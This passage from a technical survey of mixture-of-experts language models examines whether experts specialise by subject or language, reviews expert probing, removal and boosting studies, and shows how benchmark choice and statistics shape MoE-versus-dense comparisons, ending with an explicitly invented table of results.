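The pattern does not hold for individual problems. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routed tokens. These lists were only about 60% similar when different models answered the same question, much the same as when one model answered different questions. They overlapped far more when the same model answered the same question. The way a model writes therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the problem does. But all the solutions were to competition mathematics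 questions, so we can't tell from this result whether mathematics as a whole has its own experts.

Languages allow a cleaner comparison, because a translation keeps the content fixed. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran the same sentences in English and 12 other languages through four MoE models. They averaged the routing weights over all tokens because routing varies too much between tokens to rely on the last one alone. Routing for other languages generally differed from English most in the first and last layers and least in the middle ones. Routing for mathematics and medicine differed from general text most in the middle layers, though this pattern was weaker.

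They then listed the experts whose share of tokens was at least 30 percentage points higher for a particular language or subject than for general English text. In none of the four models was any expert on both the language list and the subject list. This is fairly strong evidence that routers separate some kinds of input, though token counts don't show what the experts do with the tokens.

### Probing the neurons inside experts

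Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether neurons in experts are less polysemantic than those in dense models, meaning that each responds to fewer unrelated things. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of program code, and collected 5,000 tokens for each, half of them examples of the concept. For each concept, they picked the k neurons in an expert or dense feed-forward layer whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. They scored the classifier by F1, which is 1 when it finds every example and has no false positives. If it scores well with only one neuron, that neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept.

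With a single neuron, the experts often scored close to 1, while dense models with about the same number of active parameters scored clearly lower. OLMoE's experts also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model with about as many parameters as OLMoE has in total, so having more total parameters doesn't alone explain the gap. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth. These results agree with those from toy networks, where splitting features among experts reduced the overlap between the features.

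The procedure favours the experts, though. A probe on an expert gets only the tokens the router sent there, so part of the classification has already been done. Unless the experimenter rebalances the examples afterwards, this filtering can also inflate the score. If 95% of the tokens reaching an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers yes gets an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set. Herbst and colleagues also report the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gives OLMoE 1,024 candidates (16 layers of 64 experts) and a dense model of the same depth only 16. Giving the dense model's probes similarly filtered tokens would show how much of the gap comes from the neurons.

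They also used a language model to label whole experts. It read the 20 passages on which an expert's output was largest and wrote a one-sentence label. A scoring model then used the label to tell passages that activated the expert from passages that activated others, and most labels scored above 0.8. Many labels describe narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and a Qwen3 expert handles the administrative geography of Iran. The researchers conclude that experts specialise in small tasks, rather than in broad subjects or simple token processing.

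To check the labels, the researchers wrote new sentences to fit each one and measured how much each expert contributed to the predicted word. In most cases the labelled expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight means only that the router picked the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out about 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% if it chose eight of the 64 experts at random. The labels therefore predict routing well, but this test is weaker evidence of what the experts compute.

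Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give a different picture of experts in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a few active features out of a large set. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would pick it, and they sorted features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with 16.6 for random features. They reckon that an expert devoted to one coherent subject would occupy a single cluster. That is a harsh standard, since a subject such as medicine might cover several clusters, but 11 is still closer to chance than to one.

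They suggest two reasons why an expert might serve many unrelated topics. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference. Load balancing may also be a cause. A small batch contains only a few documents, so a penalty that spreads its tokens over all the experts also sends tokens on the same subject to different experts.

Neurons may specialise more than experts do. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons in each layer by how much they contribute on a given domain. A neuron's contribution is the product of its activation, its expert's routing weight and the length of the vector it writes out. Across six models, the top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of the same domain and by 15–24% between two different domains, compared with about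 6% expected by chance.

The neurons important to only one domain were spread over experts that serve several domains, but for a given domain, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of them. On fresh text, those experts received a share of that domain's tokens 4 to 26 percentage points higher than their share of other domains' tokens. An expert can therefore serve several domains and still specialise partly in one.

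Format mattered as well as subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended text on the same subject, the top neurons overlapped by only 35%. So a comparison between mathematics quizzes and code files would partly measure the difference in format.

### Removing experts and boosting them

To test whether a model needs an expert for one domain, an experimenter removes the expert and measures the change in loss on every domain. Suppose that removing one expert raises the loss by 0.10 on code and 0.01 on law, while removing another, equally used expert raises both by 0.03. The first expert is then a code specialist in the full sense. Without comparisons to other domains and another expert, a rise in loss shows only that the model used the expert that was removed.

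Wang, Xu and colleagues removed the standing committee from one layer at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of MMLU questions the model answered correctly fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle one and 3% for a late one. They didn't remove equally busy experts from outside the committee for comparison, which they list as a limitation. With the late layer's committee removed, the model still answered 62% of the questions but got only about one in twenty of those right, far worse than guessing. The removal probably damaged the model's output in general, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about what the committee did.

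Testing only on prompts can also make experts seem less important than they are. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them by their use on a single hand-written paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but much more on text that included the model's answers.

Boosting an expert is the opposite experiment. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, first marked the tokens in a domain's questions that most affected the loss, and called these domain-specific and the rest common. They then gave expert e the score

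$$g(e) = P(e \mid \text{domain}) \times \left[ P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e) \right]$$

An expert that is active on 40% of the domain's tokens, 70% of them domain-specific, scores 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16. Tripling the routing weight of the highest-scoring expert raised accuracy in all ten models tested, by 3% to 45%, on a sample of mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Boosting more experts raised average accuracy over four subjects by 1.5 points in one version of Qwen3 and by 14.5 points in gpt-oss-120b.

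The score doesn't compare domains, so an expert that handles the important tokens in every subject, as a member of a standing committee might, would also rank highly. Boosting the mathematics experts on biology questions, or boosting random experts, would test whether the gain depends on the domain. The published ablations vary the number of boosted experts and the strength of the boost.

Their largest gains may have another cause. Boosting raised gpt-oss-120b's chemistry score from 50.2% to 79.2%, but ordinary fine-tuning reached 79.8%, and a rival method that boosts experts linked to reasoning reached 78.0%. Three quite different changes each added 28 to 30 points, so the baseline was probably failing for some simple reason. The smaller effects are close to noise. In gpt-oss-20b on biology, boosting 20 experts raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, while boosting 10 lowered it to 73.3%. Cutting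 the weights of the same 20 experts to a tenth also raised accuracy slightly, to 77.0%.

The boosting experiment by Bandarkar and colleagues is more informative because they varied which layers they intervened in. They found the experts that models use for mathematics in English and boosted them while the models answered mathematics questions in ten other languages. This raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points in three models when done in the middle layers, but intervening in other layers made the models worse. The gains are modest evidence, because the team tuned the settings for each model and English accuracy fell slightly in all three. Still, the gains suggest that other languages benefit from sharing the experts that English uses in the middle layers, which fits *PiKE*'s finding that gradients from different languages seldom conflict.

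### Where the findings conflict

Several of these results measure different things. A standing committee can take most of the softmax weight at one token while the remaining experts vary by domain. In a layer that runs eight experts per token, three of them can't receive more than 3/8 of the token visits, however large their weights. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain why experts overlap or differ, and their bound is compatible with either pattern. Experts can also specialise by language in the outer layers and by subject in the middle layers of the same model.

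The evidence for a standing committee conflicts with the evidence for experts that lean towards a domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both studied OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In Qwen3, the experts that lean towards a domain received a share of its tokens 26 percentage points higher than their share of other domains' tokens. That is hard to reconcile with top experts that barely change between domains, unless the last token of an exam question is a special case. The evidence from all tokens deserves more weight, because the feed-forward layers process all of them.

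The studies also disagree about how coherent an expert is. Herbst and colleagues could describe most OLMoE experts in one sentence, while Lasy and colleagues found that an expert's features scatter over many topics. The difference is partly due to the inputs each group examined. Herbst's group wrote labels from the 20 passages where an expert's output was largest, while the features that Lasy's group used to predict routing also cover the expert's weaker outputs. An expert might have its largest outputs when closing LaTeX brackets and still handle many unrelated tokens. Testing each label on a random sample of the expert's tokens would be fairer.

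None of the procedures described so far finds experts that each specialise in a broad subject. *Specialization through Collaboration* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for specialisation in groups of experts that are active together across layers, and reports groups for functions such as mathematical reasoning and grammar processing. If this is right, examining one expert at a time will miss much of the specialisation.

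### Whether experts that follow topics improve the full model

Hashing is a fixed routing rule that gives each expert an arbitrary slice of the vocabulary, so no expert specialises in a subject. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021), it compared favourably on several datasets with Switch Transformers and BASE Layers, two methods that choose experts during training. This was an early sign that a model can do without topical experts. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since Clark and colleagues later compared hashing with learned routers and found one that does better.

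Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, ran a more direct test. They trained two MoE models with the same design on the same data, and changed the training of one so that its experts would follow topics. Tokens in one document usually share a subject, so the changed model makes them share experts. For a document of T tokens, let p_t be the router's softmax weights for token t. The document's expert pool is

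$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

which means the d experts with the highest average weight. Each token then picks its active experts from the pool alone, with the weights rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose a document has two tokens, whose weights over four experts are (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4). The average weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.25, so a pool of two contains experts 1 and 2. If the model runs one expert per token, it now sends the second token to expert 2 instead of expert 4.

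The model had about 1 billion active and 14 billion total parameters. Each layer had 127 routed experts and one shared expert, with eight active per token. The EMO team drew a random pool size for each document, between 8 and all the routed experts. They also computed the load-balancing loss over many documents. When they computed it over only a few, training became unstable, because the loss pushed each document's tokens towards different experts while the pool kept them within the same set. Lasy and colleagues suspect that the same load-balancing pressure scatters topics across experts in ordinary MoE models.

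EMO's experts did specialise by topic. When the EMO team grouped tokens by how the router treated them, the standard model's groups were kinds of word, such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's were subjects, such as health, news reporting and US politics. The team also compared expert use across 24 categories of web page. Most pairs of categories had similar expert use in the standard model (cosines above 0.6) and much less similar use in EMO (below 0.4), especially in later layers.

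These are the full models' scores, in per cent. The dense model has as many active parameters as the MoE models.

| Model | Training tokens | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five question-answering tests | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MoE | 1 trillion | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 1 trillion | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| Dense | 130 billion | 54.1 | 41.5 | 33.0 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
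| Standard MoE | 130 billion | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| EMO | 130 billion | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |

Topical experts brought no clear gain to the full model. At both training lengths, EMO is slightly ahead of the standard MoE model on MMLU and slightly behind it on the other four measures. After 130 billion tokens, both MoE models beat a dense model with the same number of active parameters by a wide margin. On MMLU, the standard model leads it by 4.5 points and EMO by 5.1. The standard model's experts mostly specialise by type of word, so most of the gain over the dense model can't depend on experts specialising by subject.

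That fits the storage explanation, since both MoE models store about 14 times as many parameters as the dense one. A weaker form of the specialisation claim could still hold, because sorting tokens by word type also divides labour and might reduce interference. The comparison did not include a dense model with 14 billion parameters, which would show how much of the gain storage explains.

### Running the model on a subset of its experts

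Topical experts are useful when a user wants only part of the model. EMO chose which experts to keep by averaging the router's weights over the tokens of sample questions from one subject and taking the experts with the highest averages in each layer. It deleted the rest and tested the smaller model on new questions from the same subject. It repeated this for 16 groups of MMLU subjects and averaged the scores.

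When each layer kept only 32 of its 128 experts, EMO lost about one point of accuracy and the standard MoE model lost about 10. With 16 experts, EMO lost about three points and the standard model about 15. A more elaborate method of choosing experts helped the standard model when it kept many of them, but accuracy still fell sharply as it kept fewer.

The EMO team also took the standard model after its trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more with the document pools switched on. Its scores are in the last column:

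| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, GSM8K | Standard model with late pools, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

The late training recovered part of the benefit, so a developer can make an existing model's experts somewhat more topical without starting again.

Removing experts reduces memory use but leaves the arithmetic per token unchanged, because each token still uses eight experts. From the rounded sizes, each expert has about 0.11 billion parameters across all layers, so a model with 32 experts per layer stores a little under 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion. A fair comparison is therefore with a small model trained from scratch. After 130 billion training tokens, EMO cut down to 32 experts matched or beat an MoE model built with 32, and EMO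 cut down to eight experts matched or beat the dense model.

Ordinary MoE models do better in subset tests that remove less of the model. Tang and colleagues report dropping up to half the experts with little loss by keeping groups that work together. Zhou and colleagues removed individual neurons instead of whole experts and kept the same set for all domains. With 75% of the neurons left, six models retained on average 91–98% of their original performance. In GLM-4.7-Flash, their method scored 2.9 points higher over eleven tasks than a method that removes whole experts. Their probing suggests that a domain's neurons are spread over many mixed experts, in which case deleting whole experts discards some neurons that the domain needs.

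EMO's subsets also have the drawback that the user has to know the subject in advance. The averages above exclude MMLU's catch-all category, which the EMO team left out and which holds questions that fit no subject. On those questions, EMO's subsets of 32 and 8 experts did worse than the MoE and dense models of the same size trained from scratch.

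## Choosing benchmarks and reading their results

Most comparisons of MoE and dense models report benchmark scores, and the choice of benchmarks can hide or exaggerate an MoE gain. A score depends on what the test asks for, how closely its questions resemble the training text and how many questions there are. A benchmark also describes only the data used to test a model, whereas the heterogeneity claim is about the data used to train it.

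### Training mix and test mix

Suppose a dense model and an MoE model both train on web text, code and law, and an evaluator tests them only on law. The dense model used the same weights to learn all three sources, so any interference between the sources during training could lower its law score. Comparing the architectures on uniform data would therefore require a second pair of models trained only on law. Likewise, a test covering twenty subjects does not show how the architectures compare on mixed data if both models trained on a single source.

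The advantage of MoE models over dense ones can depend heavily on the test data, even when the training mix stays fixed. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) compared dense models of up to 13 billion parameters with MoE models of up to 1.1 trillion total parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens from the same six English collections of books, news, encyclopaedia articles and web pages. On held-out text from those collections, a dense model would need 8 to 16 times as much compute to match an MoE model. On the Pile, a set of 22 sources that includes scientific papers, program code and film subtitles, it would need only 2 to 4 times as much. On one of those sources, a set of mathematics problems, the largest MoE model only slightly outperformed its dense counterpart, with a perplexity of 7.63 against 7.66.

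The gain was smaller on the Pile than on the training text, although the Pile is more varied. It was largest on the sources most like the training collections. This fits the explanation that the extra weights store more of the training text, which helps less on text unlike it. We can learn little from this result about the effect of heterogeneity in training, because that was the same for every model.

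The unit of measurement matters too. To estimate the compute a dense model needs for a score t, Artetxe and colleagues interpolated between the two dense models that scored just below and just above it:

$$\log c(t) = (1-r)\log c_{\text{lo}} + r \log c_{\text{hi}}, \qquad r = \frac{t - t_{\text{lo}}}{t_{\text{hi}} - t_{\text{lo}}}$$

Their MoE model with 52 billion total parameters took 1.30 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train and scored 64.9% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. Dense models scored 58.4% with 3.57 × 10²¹ FLOPs and 65.9% with 7.08 × 10²¹. Here r is 0.87, so a dense model would need about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 5 times as much as the MoE model. The same calculation for three more benchmarks, beside the scores of the dense model closest in compute (1.06 × 10²¹ FLOPs), gives:

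| Benchmark | Dense | MoE | Gain in points | Compute a dense model needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 46.2% | 64.9% | 18.7 | 5.0 times |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 70.6% | 76.8% | 6.2 | 6.1 times |
| ReCoRD (reading news articles) | 78.1% | 83.4% | 5.3 | 2.7 times |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 54.2% | 57.4% | 3.2 | 2.2 times |

The gain on HellaSwag is three times the gain on PIQA in points, but smaller when measured by the extra compute a dense model would need to match it, because dense models improve slowly on PIQA as they grow. The kind of task on which MoE models appear to help most can therefore depend on which measure is used.

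The result can also depend on whether the models are fine-tuned before the test. Without further training, an MoE model with 207 billion total parameters beat a dense model of similar compute on HellaSwag by 70.5% to 58.4%. After fine-tuning on the task, the dense model rose to 74.1% and the MoE model fell to 42.2%. Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds in the same way, and a method designed for MoE models might have avoided the drop.

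### What an average hides

Suppose an MoE model gains 5 points in two of ten domains and nothing in the other eight. Its average gain is 1 point. If the benchmark has 100 questions per domain and both models get about half of them right, each model's overall score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points if their errors are independent, so a 1-point gain would be indistinguishable from noise. Looking only at the two affected domains helps somewhat, but they have 200 questions between them, which gives a standard error of 5 points, as large as the gain itself. For a 5-point gain to be two standard errors from zero, the affected domains would need about 800 questions. For the 1-point average gain, the whole benchmark would need about 20,000.

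The comparison is somewhat more precise because both models answer the same questions. If they disagree on 20% of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points instead of 2.2. Choosing the domains after seeing the scores makes the comparison less reliable. With ten domains and no real gain in any of them, there is about a 20% chance that at least one shows a gain of two standard errors. An evaluator who wants to claim a gain in particular domains should name them in advance or confirm the gain on new questions.

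Averages can also make a gain that comes largely from one benchmark look broad. The largest MoE model of Artetxe and colleagues averaged 75.0% over six benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for the dense model closest in compute. HellaSwag, where the MoE model led by 8.4 points, accounted for almost half of the total gain. On ReCoRD the gain was 0.5 points.

Some benchmarks can't show a gain because both models score close to guessing. *MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026) compared pairs of small MoE models with equal active compute, where one model in each pair stored five to six times as many parameters as the other. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, the extra parameters changed the score by +3.3, −1.2, +3.5 and −2.0 points in four pairs. All eight scores lay between 50% and 55%, each with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the results are consistent with either no effect or a moderate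 one. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the standard error was under 0.3 points and the larger model scored higher in all four pairs, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. These standard errors cover only the sample of questions, and not the variation from training the same model with another seed, which can't be measured from one run.

### Recall and reasoning in *Mixture of Parrots*

Benchmarks also differ in the abilities they test. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding experts while keeping active parameters fixed improves memorisation more than reasoning. They proved results for two simplified tasks, trained models on synthetic versions of those tasks, and finally pretrained language models.

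The reasoning task uses a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The model must say whether any point is joined to both a start and a destination. In a one-layer transformer, attention has to gather the neighbours of both into one vector before the feed-forward layer or the experts can use them. A vector with one entry per point is enough. If the start is joined to points 1 and 3, and the destination to points 3 and 4, marking neighbours with a 1 gives the lists (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Their sum is (1, 0, 2, 1). The 2 means that point 3 is joined to both, so a path runs through it.

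Jelassi and colleagues prove that the vector cannot be much narrower than this. For a graph with V points and an input of N tokens, the width times the number of attention heads must be at least proportional to V / log N. Experts run after attention, so adding more of them can't recover information that the vector was too narrow to hold.

The theorem's width requirement hurts MoE models when the comparison matches total parameters. A dense layer of width m has roughly m² weights and K experts of width m′ have roughly K m′², so equal totals require m′ = m/√K. With 64 experts, the MoE model is an eighth as wide as the dense one, and with enough experts it becomes too narrow for the task. A dense model that narrow would also fail, so the theorem is about width, not routing. It gives a dense model no advantage in a matched-active comparison where both models have the same width.

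The memory task is to store arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a dense model needs about n parameters. An MoE model with K experts and width m also stores about n, but it needs only

$$\frac{n}{K} + K m$$

active parameters. With a billion inputs, a width of 1,000 and 1,000 experts, that is 2 million active parameters instead of a billion. The router in the proof chooses an expert from the signs of a few entries in the input. Inputs that share an expert have nothing useful in common, so the saving doesn't require the data to contain any tasks.

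The synthetic experiments agreed with the theory. In one, models learned a phone book of invented five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, and the score was the largest book from which they could recall at least 90% of the numbers tested. This score depended on total parameters for both dense and MoE models. An MoE model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the other experiment, models learned to find the shortest path between two points on graphs of 50 points, and were tested on new graphs. Accuracy depended on active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

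Jelassi and colleagues pretrained language models of up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens, using two data mixes, one of educational web text and encyclopaedia articles and the other of mathematics. MoE and dense models with equal total parameters scored about the same on five sets of factual questions, such as TriviaQA, but the MoE models scored lower on commonsense and mathematics tests. Because every model trained on the same number of tokens, the dense models used far more computation than MoE models of equal total size, which makes the similar scores on factual questions the more striking result.

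Comparing models with the same perplexity on held-out text shows what each kind is good at when both predict text equally well. In one study that did this, MoE models did better than dense models on factual questions and about the same on reasoning. The study also found that, on mathematics, larger MoE models had a wider gap than dense ones between accuracy on training problems and accuracy on new problems, a sign that they had memorised more of the training problems.

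### Whether the split holds up

Later studies support part of this finding but find that it depends on compute and data. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of inactive experts from 0 to 98%. At a fixed training budget, sparser models reached a lower pretraining loss, provided their total size could grow, in line with the later predictions of Sarkar and colleagues. Among models with equal perplexity, sparsity made no difference on most benchmarks, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD and CoQA.

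The paper's introduction describes these as tasks that presumably need more reasoning. Their answers are also in the passage the model has just read, so stored facts help least. Abnar and colleagues suggest that sparser models do worse because they do less computation per token at test time, but say this needs further analysis. In a small follow-up, they had existing models solve school mathematics problems with longer and longer written working. One MoE model gained more accuracy per extra word than the trend for dense models of its active size would predict, but a single MoE model is weak evidence.

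Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, ran the most direct later test. They trained MoE models on 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, scientific text and a little code, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 active. As they added experts, the pretraining loss kept falling, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag kept rising. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, two sets of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at roughly 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this corpus.

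With few active parameters, sparser models were better at mathematics too, but with many, models that ran a larger share of their experts did better. A separate set of models trained mostly on Python code showed the same reversal on two programming tests. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and taking the most common of 128 answers to each problem both raised the scores without changing the pattern.

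The split between recall and reasoning reappears, but more weakly, since extra experts helped reasoning up to a point. Part of the later decline may come from undertraining, and Nakamura and colleagues expect that a larger corpus could shift the best design towards sparser models. Their sweep compares sparser with denser MoE models, so it doesn't show at what point an ordinary dense model would win.

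In the MoRE experiments, a router that needed less compute made it possible to run layers with many more experts. Adding stored parameters at equal active compute raised scores on two tests of factual recall, TriviaQA in every pair compared and Natural Questions in three of four. It also raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 0.6 to 7.0 points. The extra parameters did not improve recall at the expense of reasoning there, though science questions also require knowledge.

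Papers also label the same benchmarks differently. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as a commonsense reasoning test, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorisation. ARC-Easy is commonsense in *Mixture of Parrots* and world knowledge in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. Moving two tests from one group to the other can change a finding about "reasoning benchmarks", so results for each benchmark are more useful than group averages.

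### ImageNet and the fading gain

Image classification offers a case where the data and the task stay fixed but the gain disappears. Videau, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Experts for Image Classification*, put experts into two families of image classifiers. In one experiment, they pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large set of labelled photographs, and measured accuracy on ImageNet's standard thousand classes. These are the results for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with eight experts in two of its layers:

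| Active parameters | Dense accuracy | MoE accuracy | MoE gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 million | 82.9% | 83.5% | 0.6 |
| 50 million | 84.6% | 84.9% | 0.3 |
| 89 million | 85.8% | 85.7% | −0.1 |

The test set has 50,000 images, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.2 points or a little less. The first gain is probably real, but the others may not be. Elsewhere in the study, gains also faded as models approached 100 million active parameters. This trend fits the larger gain that Cheng and colleagues reported on ImageNet for classifiers with only 4 million active parameters.

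The variety of the images can't explain why the gain from experts fades as models grow, because every model trained on the same images. Extra experts may help a small dense network because it lacks capacity, and help a larger one less. The training recipe can matter as much as size. With an older recipe, adding experts raised a vision transformer's score from 81.8% to 82.2%. A newer recipe raised the dense model to 82.8%, but the MoE version scored 82.5%.

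Adding experts worked better with more training data. Using 16 experts lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy when it trained on the smaller ImageNet set, but not when it trained on ImageNet-21k. *Hard Mixtures of Experts for Large Scale Weakly Supervised Vision* (2017) similarly reported clear gains on YFCC100M, a much larger photo collection, but no improvement in accuracy on ImageNet. YFCC100M is probably also more varied, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

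An MoE model can also match a dense model on ImageNet but do worse on harder images. One of Videau and colleagues' vision transformers scored 85.2% on ImageNet both with and without experts. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the dense version scored 56.0% and the MoE version 48.1%.

### Stored knowledge or conflicting tasks

The need for stored knowledge explains more of these results than conflict between tasks does. Phone book entries all have the same form and call for the same computation, yet the phone book produced one of the largest MoE gains per active parameter. The storage explanation also predicts the tie between dense and MoE models of equal total size on factual questions, where the MoE model should have kept a lead if conflict were the main cause.

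Other results fit this pattern less well. HellaSwag has shown some of the largest gains, although it tests whether a model can pick a plausible continuation rather than recall a fact. Doing well on it may depend on familiarity with many everyday situations, which is also a kind of stored knowledge, but that is an after-the-fact explanation. Artetxe and colleagues did not explain why results differed between tasks. *Slicing and Dicing*, however, found similar trends across its test domains, which suggests that large differences between benchmarks aren't inevitable.

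The two explanations also overlap. Thousands of unrelated facts stored in one set of weights can interfere with one another, as in the toy networks that packed too many features into too few dimensions. A dense model that forgets facts for this reason suffers from both interference and a shortage of storage, and making it larger relieves both. An evaluator can still test whether a gain depends on stored facts by asking each question twice, once alone and once with a passage that contains the answer. If the MoE model leads only without the passage, its advantage comes from recalling facts better.

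No benchmark result in this section tests the heterogeneity claim directly, because none of the studies trained matched pairs on both a data mixture and its separate sources. *Mixture of Parrots* has a language mix and a mathematics mix, but it tested the two groups of models on different benchmarks.

### What a report should contain

A report that can support a claim about mixed data needs four things:

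- **Loss for each domain**, with the domain's share of the training mix. Loss uses every token and so detects smaller differences than accuracy does. Benchmark scores are still worth reporting, since StepFun's repeated-text runs lost most of their exam knowledge while the loss barely moved, but each score needs its number of questions and standard error.
- **Both matching rules**, because the gain can change sign between them, as it did in Wael's TinyStories runs. The report should also give the training compute and tokens of every model.
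- **Several seeds for every model**, including the dense baselines, with the spread between them. Standard errors over test questions don't replace these.
- **A uniform control corpus**, ideally one for each source in the mix, on which the same three models train from scratch.

The invented results below show how these parts work together. Each figure is an MoE gain in loss, averaged over seeds, with a standard error of about 0.01.

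| Test source | Share of mix | Trained on the mix, matched-active | Trained on the mix, matched-total | Trained on that source alone, matched-active | Trained on that source alone, matched-total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | 50% | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Code | 40% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Law | 10% | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Weighted average | | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 |

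On law, the MoE model trained on mixed data keeps a lead of 0.12 over a dense model of equal total size, and the lead vanishes when both train on law alone. The heterogeneity claim predicts this pattern, and it appears on the rarest source, where the formulas of Sun and colleagues put most of the advantage. For the encyclopaedia and code, the MoE model's gains are the same with and without mixing, and the larger dense model removes them. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the MoE model gains from storage and that mixing the data adds almost nothing.
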